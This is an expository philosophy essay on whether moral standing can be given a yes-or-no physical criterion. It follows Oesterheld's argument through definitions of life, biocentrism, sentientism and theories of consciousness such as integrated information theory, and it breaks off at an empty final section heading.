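# Goal-directed behaviour and yes-or-no criteria of moral standing

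## What moral standing is and what a physical criterion for it must do

Moral standing, also called moral status or moral considerability, is the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Many ethical theories grant it only to beings with some further property, such as life, consciousness, the ability to suffer, personhood, free will or moral judgement, and they usually treat that property as something a being either has or lacks. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (*Synthese*, 2018; first published in 2016), Caspar Oesterheld wrote that all of these theories face a difficulty, because it seems very hard to give any such property a yes-or-no definition that covers every physical system. He added that the versions of these properties that come in degrees often involve goal-directed behaviour. Such behaviour tends towards some outcome across varying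 conditions, and an observer can predict it well by assuming the outcome is a goal. For example, a dog may get round one fence after another to reach its food.

Oesterheld took the idea from essays by Brian Tomasik, who had asked whether video-game characters, or even the processes of fundamental physics, might matter morally. He needed the idea in order to state preference utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total satisfaction of preferences, precisely enough to apply to a mathematical model of a physical world. To add up the preferences in such a world, one must first know where they are.

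### Patients and agents

*Moral Status*, a chapter of a bioethics book, says a being has moral standing if and only if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and have them for its sake. A person who wrecks a working car for no reason may wrong its owner but not the car, so the car fails the second condition. The chapter's test case is a wild bird that someone beats to death where nobody will ever find out. The act seems wrong even though no owner loses anything and no bystander takes offence, and the obvious explanation is that the bird has moral standing.

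The words "for its sake" exclude reasons that concern only others. Kant held that people who are cruel to animals may become cruel to humans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out, that is a reason to be gentle with a dog even if the dog has no standing. We also can't infer a being's standing from how wrong it is to harm it. It may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than to kill a stranger's, but the two children have the same standing.

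A being with moral standing is a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, but a newborn is only a patient. This distinction matters here because two of the properties listed above, free will and moral judgement, seem at first to be conditions for being an agent. Treating them as conditions for being a patient requires further argument.

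For a utilitarian, a being has moral standing when its interests count in the sum that determines which action is best. For opponents of utilitarianism, it has standing when there are reasons to act for its sake that can prevail even when another action would produce a better sum. Oesterheld's problem arises within utilitarianism, but a defender of rights who wants to know which physical things have rights will face much the same problem.

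### Sharp lines, borderline cases, degrees and doubt

Debates about who has standing often mix up four situations. Growing up supplies an example of each.

- A binary criterion is a test that every being either passes or fails. "Has reached her eighteenth birthday" is such a test.
- Some binary criteria have borderline cases, in which no fact settles whether the term applies, however much anyone knows. "Is grown up", in the everyday sense, is a yes-or-no description, but there are nineteen-year-olds about whom no further information would decide it.
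- A graded criterion is a test whose result is an amount, such as age in years.
- Finally, there can be uncertainty about whether someone meets a sharp criterion. A refugee without a birth certificate either has or has not turned eighteen, and the officials cannot tell which.

We can distinguish a borderline case from mere uncertainty by imagining that we know every physical fact. We would then know the refugee's age, but the nineteen-year-old would still be just as hard to classify.

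Research on fish shows how easily the probability that a being has moral standing can be confused with the degree of standing it has. *Moral Status* defends the binary criterion that all and only sentient beings have standing, where sentience is the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. It also reports that fish show pain behaviour when experimenters put a noxious chemical on their lips, and show less of it after a dose of morphine. This finding makes it more probable that fish meet the criterion, but gives no support to the idea that they meet it partly.

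Probability and degree can look the same in a calculation, though. If one person gives fish a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, and another is certain that fish are sentient to 30 per cent of the human degree, both may multiply a fish's interests by 0.3. They still disagree about the world, since a better experiment could push the probability close to 0 or 1 without changing the degree.

*Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how best to divide resources among animals, separates three things that bear on the question of what exactly comes in degrees. The first is whether a being counts at all. Anything with even a little moral worth of its own counts, while a coffee mug does not. The second is the being's capacity for welfare, meaning the range between the best and the worst its life can be. The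 third is the weight that others must give to its interests, for which Rethink Priorities reserves the term "moral status".

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks beings differ in their capacity for welfare but not in the weight their interests deserve. In his view, a pain of given intensity and length is equally bad in a mouse and a human, but a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would because she remembers and anticipates more. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the weight varies too, partly because of a puzzle about equality. Suppose a mouse's welfare can reach 10 and a human's 100, and that a mouse is now at 9 and a human at 10. If fairness means helping the worse-off first, and every interest has the same weight, the mouse comes first, although it is already doing nearly as well as a mouse can. Kagan cannot accept this conclusion.

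Rethink Priorities puts Singer's and Kagan's views on one scale by multiplying a being's welfare by a number from 0, for no standing, to 1, for the highest status. For Singer, the number is 1 for every being that counts. For Kagan, it varies among those beings, and he guesses that about six levels would be enough in practice. So a person can hold that standing is strictly yes or no and still think that beings differ enormously in how much they matter. If a graded criterion gives every physical object some positive amount of standing, however tiny, then everything has standing and all the real disagreement is about the amounts.

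Any single property can be the basis for either a threshold or a scalar conception of moral standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the capacity to value things as its example. On a threshold conception, a being that can value one thing on rare occasions has the same standing as a being that values many things daily. On a scalar conception, the first being has less standing. Philosophers have criticised such thresholds as arbitrary. Oesterheld makes a different objection, that nobody can say in physical terms where the property is present.

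### What a universal definition demands

Defining a property universally in a physical system requires a rule whose only input is a description of the system's physical states and how they change. The description cannot use words such as "agent", "pain" and "wants", because those are the things the rule is supposed to find. The rule has to apply to any material, including neurons, silicon and materials no one has yet come across, and it has to return a result in every case.

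The usual formulas of utilitarian theory take the set of agents as given. Oesterheld compares his own formula with two earlier ones. The economist John Harsanyi writes total welfare as the sum of U_n over all agents n in a set N, where U_n is the welfare of agent n. James Gips, who wrote on ethical robots, multiplies each U_n by a weight w_n. Taking N as given is harmless in a model of trade between five people, but in a physical world, deciding what belongs in N is most of the problem.

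Ordinary inquiry into animal minds does not meet the demand either, and does not need to. It reasons by analogy from humans, whose experiences nobody seriously doubts. Human brains have receptors for benzodiazepines, the compounds that mediate anxiety, and so do the brains of many other vertebrates. Some of these animals also behave anxiously in unfamiliar places, so they probably feel something like anxiety. *Moral Status* relies on this kind of reasoning, which provides reasonable evidence about vertebrates. But it is evidence that a property is present, and it gets weaker as the anatomy becomes less like ours, until there is nothing to compare in a system with no receptors, no brain and no ancestors in common with us.

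### The Game of Life

Oesterheld tests these demands on cellular automata, simple model worlds that change step by step under a fixed rule. In his general version, such a world has a set of cells, a finite set of states a cell can be in, and a function that turns each complete state of the world into the next. A "structure" is any finite set of cells together with their states. A binary criterion of moral standing would be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each structure at each time step, while a graded criterion would assign an amount.

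The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an endless square grid. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All cells change at once:

- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

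That is the entire physics of this world. A two-by-two block of live cells lasts for ever, because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. A row of three live cells alternates between horizontal and vertical. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Patterns called guns emit gliders at regular intervals, and others called eaters absorb a glider and then return to their original form. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy--Complexity Plane* (2026) puts the Game of Life in the class of automata that produce localised structures and long-range interactions, with a mixture of order and chaos.

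It is hard to tell which patterns in a crowded grid are beings. Oesterheld prints a picture of a breeder, a pattern that leaves a trail of guns as it travels, each of which fires gliders, and remarks that it is very unclear what the agents are and what they prefer. The candidates might be each glider, each gun with or without the gliders it has already fired, or the entire breeder. The word "live" doesn't help, because it only names one of the two cell states. Persistence is no simple guide either, since after twelve steps a glider occupies none of the cells it started from. The candidates also include patterns that a person wouldn't notice. A patch of ten by ten cells contains more than 10^30 different sets of cells, and each set is a structure in Oesterheld's sense.

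Exact definitions are possible in such a world. Mathematicians have a precise test for whether a motionless pattern is one object or several. Two blocks side by side count as two objects because each would survive without the other, while some patterns in separate pieces count as one because the pieces keep each other stable. A computer can apply the test quickly. But nobody thinks it identifies the moral patients, and we still lack an exact definition that also captures what people meant by "being", "alive" or "conscious".

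More precise proposals disagree about whether the unit is a pattern in a cellular automaton or the automaton itself. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes an account by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, which starts from the biological idea that a living thing is an organisation that keeps re-creating itself. Beer finds a pattern's boundary by working out which surrounding conditions its organisation needs in order to recur. This requires choosing what to count as the organisation. The 2017 work offers a rival definition that avoids such choices by measuring how tightly integrated an entire pattern is across space and time. *Temporal Retention of Information as a Biosignature* (2026) instead argues that cellular automata are themselves an example of "livingness", parallel to biological life.

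Given enough space and time, the Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. If some computation would be enough for a mind, then some enormous Game of Life pattern would have one, and a universal criterion should identify it among the debris. Someone could still say that nothing in a toy grid matters morally, and so none of this needs settling, by denying that any computation could be enough for a mind, but that means taking a position on what minds are.

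### Oesterheld's argument, step by step

Oesterheld gives his reasons briefly, in a few sentences of a section on related work. The full argument is roughly as follows, though the numbering and some of the connecting steps are reconstructions.

1. A theory that counts interests must say whose interests count.
2. A description of the physical world does not label the beings whose interests count.
3. The usual binary criteria resist exact and universal definition in physical terms.
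4. Continuous versions of those criteria often have a connection with goal-directed behaviour.
5. So a theory may use goal-directed behaviour directly.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the Game of Life illustrates the second. The argument depends mostly on the third. Oesterheld's criteria include "being alive, the ability to suffer", "personhood", "free will, sentience and (self-)consciousness" and "the ability of moral judgment". He writes that all of them seem "very difficult to define (universally) in physical systems" in the binary sense that people intend. He does not argue the point at length. A footnote cites Stephen Wolfram and Claus Emmeche on life, Douglas Hofstadter on consciousness and Richard Arneson on personhood, but nobody on suffering, free will or moral judgement. That is reasonable in a paper about something else, but the premise remains a conjecture that readers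 have to check criterion by criterion.

Even if the conjecture is right, a vague criterion can still be useful. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but people use the word "bald" without trouble because most cases are clear. "Adult" is vague too, since people mature gradually, yet the law sets an exact age to decide who may own property or vote. A criterion of moral standing could similarly include humans and dogs, exclude mugs, and leave some cases unclear. Vagueness is a serious problem only for a theory that needs a value for every structure there is, as Oesterheld's does because he wants to sum over all of them. His own formula is probably inexact too, because it relies on probability assignments that he calls "ultimately subjective".

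For the fourth step he cites Tomasik and a single page of Wolfram. Wolfram, in *[Free] will and purpose*, a one-paragraph note in his book *A New Kind of Science*, observes that people do not regard random twitching as an exercise of will, because will seems to require a purpose. Wolfram suggests that the appearance of will depends mostly on at least short-term coherence and consistency of action, which often occurs in the class of automata to which the Game of Life belongs. This connects free will with something like goal-directedness, but it covers only one criterion on the list, and Wolfram also warns that it is in general very difficult to assess whether something has a purpose. Replacing free will with goal-directed behaviour may therefore only move the difficulty, depending on how well anyone can define and measure goals in physical terms.

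The premises permit the last step but do not require it. Children get taller as they get older, but it would still be odd to assign the vote by height. Similarly, goal-directed behaviour might accompany consciousness or life without being what makes them matter. Someone who accepts the first four steps could keep a yes-or-no criterion and accept its borderline cases, or could grade consciousness itself and leave goals out.

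The step is most natural for a preference utilitarian, who already thinks that what counts is whether beings get what they want, and much less natural for someone who thinks that what counts is how they feel. In *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-Being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tried to account for feeling in terms of preferences too. He assumed that a moral patient's well-being depends on how far she believes her preferences are fulfilled, but conceded that this probably does not capture well-being fully.

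## Being alive

A yes-or-no criterion based on life needs a definition of life if it is to cover every physical system. Most people can easily tell living things from lifeless ones without a definition, which makes the criterion look promising. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram attributes this ease to common descent, which has left all life on Earth with an enormous number of shared structural and chemical details. But the criterion must also give the right result for things that have none of those details.

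### Three definitions and six awkward cases

Biologists and philosophers have proposed a great many definitions of life. Most of them develop one of these ideas:

- A living thing has a metabolism: it takes in matter and energy and uses them to maintain its own structure.
- Living things undergo Darwinian evolution: they reproduce, their offspring inherit variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others.
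- A living thing is autopoietic, or self-producing: it is a network of processes that keeps replacing its own components, including the boundary that holds it together.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" in the early 1970s. Etxeberria (2018), in *Autopoiesis and Natural Drift*, presents their theory as a rival to the Darwinian approach because it puts the organism's autonomy, rather than genetic information, reproduction and evolution, at the centre of biology.

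If we apply the definitions literally, we get these answers to the question "is it alive?":

| Case | Ordinary opinion | Metabolism | Darwinian evolution | Autopoiesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virus | unclear | no | yes | no |
| Dormant spore | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mule | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fire | no | yes | no | no |
| Crystal | no | no | no | no |
| Self-copying program | mostly no | no | yes, if variants compete | unclear |

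A fire takes in fuel and oxygen and keeps roughly the same shape while material passes through it, so it has a metabolism in the sense above. A bacterial spore can lie for years with almost no chemical activity and then germinate. Counting the spore as alive because it can start metabolising again would also make an unlit match a dormant fire. Crystals fail the metabolic test because they spend no energy on upkeep, but they pass an older test from thermodynamics, on which living things take disorganised material and organise it. Wolfram points out that flames pass this test too.

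The Viking spacecraft that landed on Mars in the 1970s tested for life by looking for signs of metabolism. According to *Defining life*, a historical note from Wolfram Science, they checked whether Martian soil gave off gases after receiving nutrients, and whether heating the soil first made a difference. The results were confusing, presumably because of the soil's own chemistry.

Mules are the standard problem for the Darwinian definition, since they are almost always sterile. Biologists can answer that the definition applies to populations, not individuals. That answer may work in biology, but it helps little in ethics, where the question is whether anyone can wrong a particular mule. Teaching notes from the University of Colorado also object that, under this definition, nobody could know whether a being was alive without knowing its history. Two physically identical things could differ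 in moral standing because of what happened to their ancestors.

Reproduction alone is far too easy to serve as a criterion of life. Wolfram's example is a cellular automaton in which a cell becomes black whenever an odd number of its neighbours were black at the previous step. Patterns also reproduce in a one-dimensional version, rule 90, where a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If L and R shift a whole pattern one cell to the left and right, and patterns are added so that two blacks on the same cell cancel out, then one step of the rule is L + R. Two steps are (L + R)² = L² + 2LR + R², and the middle term disappears because it adds the same pattern twice. This leaves one copy of the original two cells to the left and another two cells to the right. By the same algebra, the copies are four cells away after four steps, eight after eight, and so on for each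 power of two. They are separate once the gap is wider than the pattern.

Every pattern in this world reproduces, even random speckle. The Darwinian definition excludes these patterns because every variant multiplies at the same rate, so there is no selection. It does not exclude the programs in Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray started with an 80-instruction program that copied itself in a computer's memory. Copying errors produced variants, including parasites, which were shorter programs that reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray regarded his programs as alive, but the literary scholar Katherine Hayles wondered how anyone could believe that, or even claim to. NASA's working definition of life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. The word "chemical" excludes Ray's programs, though it is not obvious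 why chemistry should matter.

Autopoiesis does best on the six cases, and its only clear mistake is the dormant spore. But it is hard to decide how much a system must produce for itself. Humans cannot make several of the amino acids they need, and parasites depend on their hosts for far more. It is also unclear whether the components have to be molecules. Maturana and Varela illustrated the idea with a simulation on a grid, in which a catalyst kept repairing the chain of particles around it. Beer's account of self-re-creating organisation also applies to patterns in cellular automata. If it is an account of life, a five-cell glider may be alive.

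These failures are typical. In Wolfram's view, every general definition so far has included things that people do not consider alive and excluded things that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar counterexamples: geological formations are organised, fire processes energy, and prions, which are infectious proteins, evolve using complex biochemistry. Part of the problem is that people disagree about the test cases. *The Meaning of 'Life'* (2025) notes that elephants and oak trees are surely alive, but that there is little agreement about viruses, prions or plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. So when a definition conflicts with our judgement about a virus, we often cannot tell which is wrong.

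### Whether a definition is worth having

Oesterheld claims in a footnote that a yes-or-no definition of life is very hard to give. He cites Wolfram and Emmeche, but only Wolfram clearly supports the claim. Wolfram believes that no reasonable general definition is possible, because almost any general feature of life also occurs in systems with very simple rules. He expects that people would accept something as alive without question only if it resembled life on Earth in detail, down to gelatinous materials, proteins and perhaps DNA. A checklist of these features would settle most cases, but it would be a bad criterion of moral standing, since nobody has a reason to think that being gelatinous matters morally.

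Emmeche was more hopeful in his 1997 essay, *Defining Life, Explaining Emergence*. He thought that biology already contained several coherent general definitions of life, including ones based on the selection of replicators, on autopoiesis and on the interpretation of signs. If he is right, the problem is that there are too many definitions. He later discussed hidden connections between scientific biology and folk biology, people's everyday ideas about living things, in *Closure, Function, Emergence, Semiosis and Life* (2000).

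In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* (2012), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that anyone who wants to define life must mean either the everyday concept or a scientific one. Psychological evidence suggests that the everyday concept has no definition, because people do not use a fixed set of conditions to sort things into living and lifeless. Scientists could define a concept, but evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and astrobiologists would each want a different one, and there would be no point in choosing between them. Machery concludes that ethicists, among others, should stop looking for a definition.

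Knuuttila and Loettgers reply that Machery treats definitions only as ways to sort things into living and lifeless, when scientists also use some to express a theory, some to help different disciplines work together, and some to guide astronomers in what to look for on other planets. This is a good defence of definitions in astrobiology, where a rough one can be useful even if it misclassifies mules. But a yes-or-no criterion of moral standing is used only for sorting, so the reply does not help someone who wants to use life as that criterion.

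A moral philosopher could choose a definition of life and accept what it implies about spores and viruses. She would then need a moral reason for choosing that definition, and that reason would have to come from whatever makes life important.

### Why life might matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Grounds of Moral Status* mentions trees, ecosystems and even mountains among the things whose moral standing people debate. Biocentrism holds that all and only living organisms have moral standing, which includes trees but excludes mountains. The basic thought, as Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) put it in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, is that there seems to be a sense in which sunlight and water are good for a plant and a hungry herbivore is bad for it, even if the plant feels nothing.

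Kenneth Goodpaster argued in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that a being can have moral standing if others can benefit or harm it. A tree qualifies because it needs things such as sun and water, and others can meet or frustrate those needs. He rejected the view that only beings that can suffer have standing. He argued that the capacity for pleasure and pain evolved because it helps animals stay alive, so feeling serves a more basic good that plants have too.

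That last step is weak. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped to spread genes, but few parents would conclude that the genes are what really matters. Pain might likewise have evolved as a means to survival and still be what matters. The rest of the argument does not depend on this step, but it does depend on Goodpaster's account of life, which he borrowed from the philosopher Kenneth Sayre. Sayre described living systems as using metabolism and feedback to keep themselves in a stable, highly ordered state.

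Paul Taylor gave biocentrism its fullest statement in *Respect for Nature* (1986), where he called each organism a "teleological centre of life", from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. In outline, his argument runs:

1. An organism's inner processes and outward behaviour tend towards its survival, growth, repair and reproduction, and adjust when circumstances change.
2. A thing whose activity has ends of this kind has a good of its own, which others can advance or set back, whether or not it is aware of anything.
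3. It therefore makes sense to act for that thing's sake.
4. People who understand how organisms live, and see humans as one species among others, will take an attitude of respect towards every organism and regard its good as worth protecting.
5. So every organism has moral standing.

Taylor knew that the third premise does not establish the fifth. We may be able to act for the sake of a weed without having any reason to do so, and the fourth premise has to supply that reason. Many readers accept the first three premises but not the fourth.

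The second premise matters most for Oesterheld's argument, and it contains no reference to cells, DNA or descent. A crystal grows, but its growth is not directed at anything, so no state of it is better or worse for the crystal. A plant bends towards the light, and if something blocks the light it bends another way. This directedness gives the plant a good of its own, and any system with the same directedness would have one too, whatever it was made of. Goal-directed behaviour is therefore the morally relevant feature in biocentrism, and life is relevant because organisms are the most familiar things that behave this way.

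This supports the fourth step of Oesterheld's argument, that graded versions of the usual criteria are often connected with goal-directed behaviour. A graded version of metabolism or autopoiesis would measure how much of itself a system rebuilds and how much disturbance it can survive, which is close to measuring how well it pursues survival as a goal. Mix (2014) describes definitions of life in terms of an activity, a range of ways the activity can go, and a preference for one end of that range. The Darwinian definition fits less well, because its graded version would measure things like how faithfully offspring inherit variations, which requires no goals.

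### Thermostats, wheat and xenobots

A criterion based on goal-directedness would also cover some machines, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees as the weather changes. Taylor answered that machines have only the purposes people build into them, and so have no good of their own. John Basl, in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), argues that this difference does not justify biocentrists in granting moral standing to organisms but not to machines.

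Basl asks what gives a plant without feelings any ends at all. He thinks the best answer is natural selection. Roots are for absorbing water because earlier roots absorbed water and so helped plants leave more offspring. But engineers also select, keeping the designs that work and discarding the others. If selection gives roots their ends, it gives thermostats ends too, and a broken thermostat is badly off in the same sense as a wilting plant. Biocentrists must therefore either grant moral standing to thermostats or accept Basl's conclusion that having a good of this kind is not enough for standing, in which case plants lose it as well.

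A biocentrist could insist that only natural selection gives an organism a good of its own. Farmers have bred wheat for thousands of years to suit themselves, so this view has the strange result that modern wheat has less of a good of its own than the wild grasses it came from, although it grows and heals in much the same way.

A better reply starts from self-maintenance. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell, all of which can show stable or recurrent behaviour. A user decides what a thermostat is for, whereas in an organism the parts produce what the whole needs to keep going, and the whole keeps the parts working. A thermostat lasts equally well whether it is set to 15 degrees or 25. But a cell that fails to control its salt concentration dies, and the process that controlled the concentration ends too. The cell therefore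 has a stake in reaching its goal, and no observer had to assign that goal.

This difference means that thermostats and plants are not goal-directed in exactly the same sense, but it does not sharply separate living things from everything else. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves say that an internal purpose is one sign among several and cannot by itself distinguish every organism from every possible machine. A robot that found its own fuel and rebuilt its own parts would have as much at stake as a cell.

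Artificial organisms show how much the two replies differ. Xenobots consist of frog skin and heart cells in arrangements that a genetic algorithm designed by repeated variation and selection. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel report that xenobots can move through water, heal after damage and forage for single cells, and that some people hesitated to call them organisms because the early ones could not reproduce repeatedly. If ends come from natural selection, healing is the xenobot's own end, since its cells inherited the ability from frogs that survived by healing, but foraging is the engineers' end, which is an odd division within one creature. If ends come from self-maintenance, the xenobot has a good of its own to the extent that it maintains itself, which it does more than a thermostat but less than a frog.

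Ray's programs have a history of selection in which no designer picked the winners, so a biocentrist who relies on selection has trouble excluding them. A biocentrist who relies on self-maintenance can exclude them, because they do nothing to maintain the computer they run on, but must then accept a criterion that comes in degrees.

Being made by humans is a poor reason to exclude any of these systems. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel argue that if natural life is valuable in itself, artificial life might be too. They also argue that people who create an artificial being with moral standing may owe it more than strangers do, as parents owe more to their own child.

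McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, grants that plants show goal-directed behaviour and that an argument from the preferences of animals might extend to them, but he denies that we have any obligations to a new strain of wheat. Borrowing a distinction from Stephen Puryear, he says that harvesting may matter *for* the wheat, because it stops the wheat from doing what wheat does, but cannot matter *to* the wheat, which has no mind. He says the same about switching off an old computer. Biocentrism was meant to protect plants, so a biocentrist has to explain why the harvest is a loss that should concern us for the wheat's sake when the wheat has no point of view from which it is worse off.

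## Consciousness and the ability to suffer

A field of wheat presumably has no point of view, and many philosophers think this is why nobody can wrong it. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, gave this view its slogan in 1789, when he wrote that the question about the treatment of animals is "Can they suffer?" and not whether they can reason or talk.

Sentientism turns Bentham's question into a binary criterion, on which all and only sentient beings have moral standing. The philosopher Willem van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, sets out a common argument for it, which runs roughly as follows:

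1. A being has moral standing if and only if it has interests that matter morally.
2. It has such interests if and only if its life can go well or badly for it.
3. Only sentient beings have lives that can go well or badly for them.
4. Every sentient being has a life of that kind.

The third premise is controversial because many theories of welfare include goods such as knowledge and achievement. A computer that beats the best human Go player has arguably achieved something, so a sentientist has to explain why achievements benefit only beings that can feel. The fourth premise is hard to defend if "sentient" only means "conscious". Kagan imagines a creature whose only experience is an occasional sensation of blue, and it is hard to see what could be good or bad for it.

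The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, distinguishes the view that any kind of consciousness gives a being moral standing from the view that only pleasant or unpleasant consciousness does. He thinks the narrower view is almost obviously false, because he judges that a conscious being with projects but no pleasure or pain would matter about as much as a human. Both views need a physical definition of consciousness, and the narrower view also needs a definition of valence.

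The word "ability" is also vague, because abilities can be more or less remote. A tree can grow leaves now, a sapling can after some years, and an acorn can after many more. Van der Deijl imagines a woman, Constanze, whose illness keeps her conscious but leaves her experience exactly neutral. If standing requires an immediate ability to feel good or bad, she has no moral standing, although we would clearly wrong her by withholding a cure. If a remote ability is enough, a frozen embryo has standing too, which sentientists usually deny. Van der Deijl avoids the problem by making standing depend on having a level of welfare, even if that level is zero. On his view, Constanze is like someone with an empty bank account, while a rock has no account. This removes the vagueness of "ability", but standing still depends on consciousness.

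### Three theories and some very small networks

Neuroscientists study consciousness by comparing conscious and unconscious processing of the same stimulus. In a masking experiment, for example, they flash an arrow on a screen, then a second shape over it. If the gap is short, people report seeing only the second shape, although the hidden arrow still affects how quickly they react. Theories of consciousness try to identify what differs in the brain when people do see the arrow. Some of the answers are abstract enough to apply to any physical system, which makes them natural candidates for a universal definition of consciousness.

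According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. People are conscious of whatever is in the workspace. The theory fits masking experiments well, because activity spreads further through the cortex when people see the masked image than when they miss it.

Higher-order theories hold that consciousness requires a kind of self-monitoring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they explain experience through representations and their causal roles in the mind. On a typical version, a person consciously sees an arrow if and only if she also represents herself as seeing it.

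Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with the information that a system has as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. The amount of this information is a number called Φ (phi).

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, pointed out that for each of the leading models there is a tiny network that meets the model's conditions and that hardly anyone would call conscious. Their examples include these:

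- Two neurons that connect to each other form a recurrent network, one in which signals travel in loops. Some theories treat such loops as the mark of consciousness.
- Three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony.
- Seven neurons are enough for a competition in which the winning signal sustains itself for a while, as in some models of learning and working memory.
- Nine neurons, in three groups of three with weak links between the groups, can score highly on an early measure of complexity that Tononi helped to develop.

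Also requiring a large number of neurons does not help much, because ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its two neighbours, seem no likelier to be conscious than three in a row. Requiring cognition does not help much either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people do. Attention requires only an extra input from a second group of neurons, which can also be small.

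Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, applied the argument to thirteen theories. They argue that a workspace needs only a couple of outlying neurons and a small central loop that sends each one's signal to the rest, and add that the immune system also broadcasts information in this way. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness*, simulated a workspace using what they called a minimal network, though they offered it as a simplified model of processes in the brain.

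Defenders of the workspace theory usually deny that such networks are conscious and say that consciousness requires further conditions. Doerig and colleagues reply that those conditions may then provide most of the explanation. A defender could also say that the theory was only meant to explain why a person with a working human brain sees the arrow on some trials and not on others. This is a reasonable position in neuroscience, but it leaves the theory without the universal definition that a criterion of moral standing needs.

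The implications of higher-order theories depend on what counts as a higher-order thought. If it is any process that represents another process, every two-stage computer program has one. If it is a thought in the everyday sense, we cannot use the theory to determine which animals or machines have thoughts. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed a definition between these two, a monitor that judges whether a signal in the visual system reflects the outside world or comes from imagination or noise. This condition is harder to meet, since two neurons on their own have no imagination to distinguish from perception. But engineers build small circuits that separate signals from noise, so a defender of Lau's proposal would have to say exactly how much more the monitor must do.

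### Integrated information and the grid

Integrated information theory does best at covering every physical system, because anyone who knows how a system's parts affect each other can in principle calculate Φ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Hold B's present state fixed, set A's state at random, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies as a result. This quantity, EI(A→B), is the influence of A on B. Then add the influence in the other direction:

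Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system has little integrated information if it can be split into two parts that barely affect each other. Φ is therefore the value of Φ(A,B) at the system's weakest split. To find that split, one compares the values of Φ(A,B) after dividing each by the size of the smaller part. Otherwise the weakest split would usually be one that cut off a single element.

Suppose two switches each move, at every step, to the position the other held at the step before. They can be divided in only one way, and each passes one bit to the other, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch stayed where it was, Φ would be 0. Tononi accepts that very simple devices such as thermostats have a tiny amount of consciousness, so a positive Φ in small networks is not a problem for his theory.

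Aaronson's objection concerns large, simple systems, such as one that only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table, much as a CD player does to correct errors caused by scratches. Every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, and Φ comes to half the information in the system. With around 10^14 numbers in the list, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain.

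A plain square grid of XOR gates can also have a high Φ. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and each gate in the grid connects only to its neighbours. A cut through the middle of a grid of n gates breaks about √n connections, so Φ is roughly √n. A grid with a million gates on each side would have a Φ of around a million, and larger grids would have more without limit. But a single row of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is, because one cut anywhere splits it in two. Pruss (2024) notes in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the result for the grid holds even when every gate is at 0 and stays there.

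Tononi replied that the grid is conscious, as Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as it did when people learned that the Earth goes round the Sun. Aaronson answered that if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would conclude that it was measuring something other than temperature, because boiling water and ice are part of how we know what "hot" and "cold" mean. He thinks humans and walls play the same role for "conscious".

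Tononi also appealed to the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Surgeons can remove it with little effect on a patient's consciousness, and its wiring appears poorly suited to integrating information. Aaronson objects that it is inconsistent to rely on common sense about the cerebellum but dismiss common sense about grids. If we set common sense aside, as Tononi does for grids, the cerebellum might have its own consciousness that the patient never notices.

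This seems right, and it shows that Φ, like the exact definitions of life, may well fail to capture what people meant. It does not prove that the grid is unconscious. The choice of formula is also partly arbitrary. Doerig and colleagues report that other measures fit the theory's starting assumptions equally well but give very different results.

The theory also has a rule that only the subsystem with the most integrated information is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if people at a workshop talked to each other so intensively that the group's Φ exceeded each member's, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being so. Under a criterion of moral standing that used this rule, those members would lose their standing.

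### Removing neurons one at a time

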